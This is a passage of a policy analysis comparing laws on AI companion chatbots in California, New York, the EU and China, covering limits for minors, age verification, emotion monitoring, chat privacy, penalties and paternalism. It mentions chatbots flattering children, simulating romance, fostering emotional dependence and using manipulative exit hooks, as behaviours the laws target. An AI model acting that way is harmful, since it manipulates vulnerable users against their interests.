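| California, Adam's Law | January 2027, mostly July 2027 | For minors: time limits, measures against flattery and emotional reliance | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |
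| New York, existing law | Already in force | AI notice at the start and every three hours, crisis referral | $15,000 a day |
| New York, law on minors | January 2027 | For minors: ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature | $25,000 |
| EU, AI Act's ban on manipulation | February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and cause significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

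The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires its reminder only for users the company knows to be minors, while the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) already requires a notice for users of every age.

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old in the lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI nevertheless supported the bill. The default settings will limit a child's use of a companion chatbot to one hour at a time and two hours a day, with no push notifications or memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent will be able to change these settings. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, flattering a child excessively or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

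When Adam's Law takes effect in January 2027, it deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder to take a break, but the replacement rules don't start until July. For those six months, California's companion laws will apparently not require any break reminder for children.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the law's text, if a child seems about to attempt suicide, the company can either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. A child who fears her parents' reaction may be better off with the crisis line.

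New York's new law is broader than California's on flattery. Its list of unsafe features includes any "flattery or sycophancy", according to Fox Rothschild, as well as statements that imply a relationship with the user. The policy analyst Justine Gluck notes in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that several of the categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A chatbot that tells a child her essay has improved might be flattering her or giving accurate feedback. California's wording handles that case better because it covers only praise out of proportion to the context.

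The EU's ban is harder to apply to companions. A regulator would have to show that a technique was manipulative or deceptive, that it appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, and that it caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The farewell hook may meet the first condition but probably not the last, since it takes little more than a minute of a user's time. Unintended flattery might not meet the first. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Lawyers could argue that severe isolation is such a situation, but the Act doesn't mention loneliness.

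### Age checks and emotion monitoring

Rules for minors work only if companies know who is a minor. Under Adam's Law, a company must determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. On phones, the operating system will pass on an age bracket that the user or a parent entered when setting up the device. For chatbots on the web, California's proposed rules would allow companies to estimate age from a face scan, check an identity document or use a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether someone is a minor. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that asking users to state their age would not be enough.

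Adults will therefore have to prove their age to a service that may also hold their most intimate confidences. A leak that linked a verified identity to chats would be worse than the leaks so far. To limit this danger, New York requires companies to offer several ways to verify age, at least one of which doesn't need a government ID, and to delete the age data after the check, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. But going without proper checks also has risks, as the complaints about minors on Replika and Character.AI show.

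Monitoring emotions is more intrusive. To notice "extreme emotions" or overdependence, as China's rules require, a provider has to continuously analyse what every user says. The Measures require providers to do this "on the premise of" protecting privacy but don't explain how. A provider could use the same analysis to find users who are easy to exploit. Notifying a user's emergency contact may also expose her to the person she is afraid of. California lets a company withhold notice from a parent if notifying them would put the child at risk of serious harm, but the Chinese text has no such exception.

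Companies can follow several useful rules without knowing anyone's age or mood, such as letting everyone leave freely, announcing closures well in advance and training their models to flatter less. Legislators worried about surveillance could start with these rules and reserve age checks for sexual or romantic role-play, where the case for excluding children is strongest.

### Limits on the use of chats

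China's rules bar providers from sharing users' conversations with third parties without explicit consent, unless another law allows it. Users can also copy and delete their chats. The draft would have required companies to get a user's consent before training a model on any of their conversations. Singer and Sheehan predicted that the government would soften this requirement, because almost all AI companies train on user data. The final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information. Much of what people tell a companion is probably sensitive, but the provider's software has to identify it as such.

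Adam's Law will forbid companies from selling what a child tells a companion chatbot or using it to target advertising. These limits start in July 2027, too late for the Character.AI sale, and they don't protect adults. Neither SB 243 nor New York's existing law restricts what a company does with chats, so the conditions that the attorneys general wanted for Character.AI's buyer would have added protections that these laws lack. Turning off memory by default also protects privacy less than it appears to, because a company can still store conversations that the chatbot no longer uses.

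### Fines, lawsuits and audits

The largest fine under China's rules is 200,000 yuan, for a provider that causes serious harm to someone's health. That is trivial for a big company in a market that Just Security puts at 50 billion yuan in 2025. Regulators can also suspend a service, and app stores must check that a companion app has filed a safety assessment. These powers probably explain why the largest platforms acted so quickly. But the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, the harm the rules were written to prevent.

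Adam's Law could be far more expensive to break. At up to $5,000 per child, a negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost as much as $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but for emotional harm they must show serious emotional distress. Like the families suing over deaths, they will also have difficulty proving causation.

The law also requires independent audits, the first by January 2029. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. A startup group had complained that the bill imposed disproportionate costs on small firms, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The exemption eases that burden, but it probably also covers most dedicated companion apps, including Character.AI, whose whole business sold for about $32 million.

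Federal regulators have done little so far. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate chatbots that act as companions. According to Just Security, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action nearly a year later. State attorneys general have relied on older consumer-protection laws, as in the eight suits against OpenAI. The new laws for minors in New York and California have not yet taken effect, so no court has tested them.

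### Do the rules reach general chatbots?

Most people in the UK survey who used AI for companionship relied on general chatbots, so a law that covers only dedicated companion apps would miss most of the people it is meant to help.

China's rules exclude question-answering and work assistants only if they don't involve continuous emotional interaction. Read literally, the rules could cover a work assistant that someone confides in every night. In practice, the leading companies removed their custom characters but left their general assistants unchanged, so someone like Ruta, who started with a letter to her landlord, would have noticed no difference.

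Regulators could classify conversations instead of products. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write China's technical standards. Under his proposal, a conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system recognises the user's emotions, this changes its replies, and it uses a structured empathetic style. This would cover Ruta's evenings with the chatbot but not her complaint letter. But the provider would have to monitor every conversation to know when the rules begin to apply.

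California's definition covers any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations, and exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Eichen and Leong expect it to include some general chatbots. Five other states, including Colorado and Connecticut, cover any bot that simulates human conversation, apart from listed exceptions. Companies have an interest in narrower definitions, and McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that they are trying to have some of their key products exempted.

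The Measures are unlikely to apply to providers based outside China, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

### Paternalism and the loss of support

The objection that rules are paternalistic is strongest when they take companions away from adults. Li compared her loss to parents forcing a couple to separate. Some Chinese users suspect that the government's real aim is to raise the birth rate, although the published rules don't mention it. The trials found no average loss of well-being from a few weeks of use, so they give little reason to override an adult's choice. The objection doesn't apply to rules on exit, hidden manipulation or the sale of chats, because these leave adults free to keep their companions.

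Children's choices deserve less deference than adults', but restrictions can also harm children. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to an earlier version of New York's bill, arguing that students from poorer families, who use AI in place of a private tutor, would suffer most if companies withdrew their products. The council represents businesses with an interest in the outcome, but companies do sometimes withdraw a feature instead of adapting it, as Doubao and Qwen did.

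People with little other support could lose the most. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told Fu that she had used AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek comfort from AI. For dependent users, that could mean months of notice before a companion closes, a chance to say goodbye and an introduction to human support. Researchers could check after six months whether users who get this help are doing better than users whose companion simply disappears.
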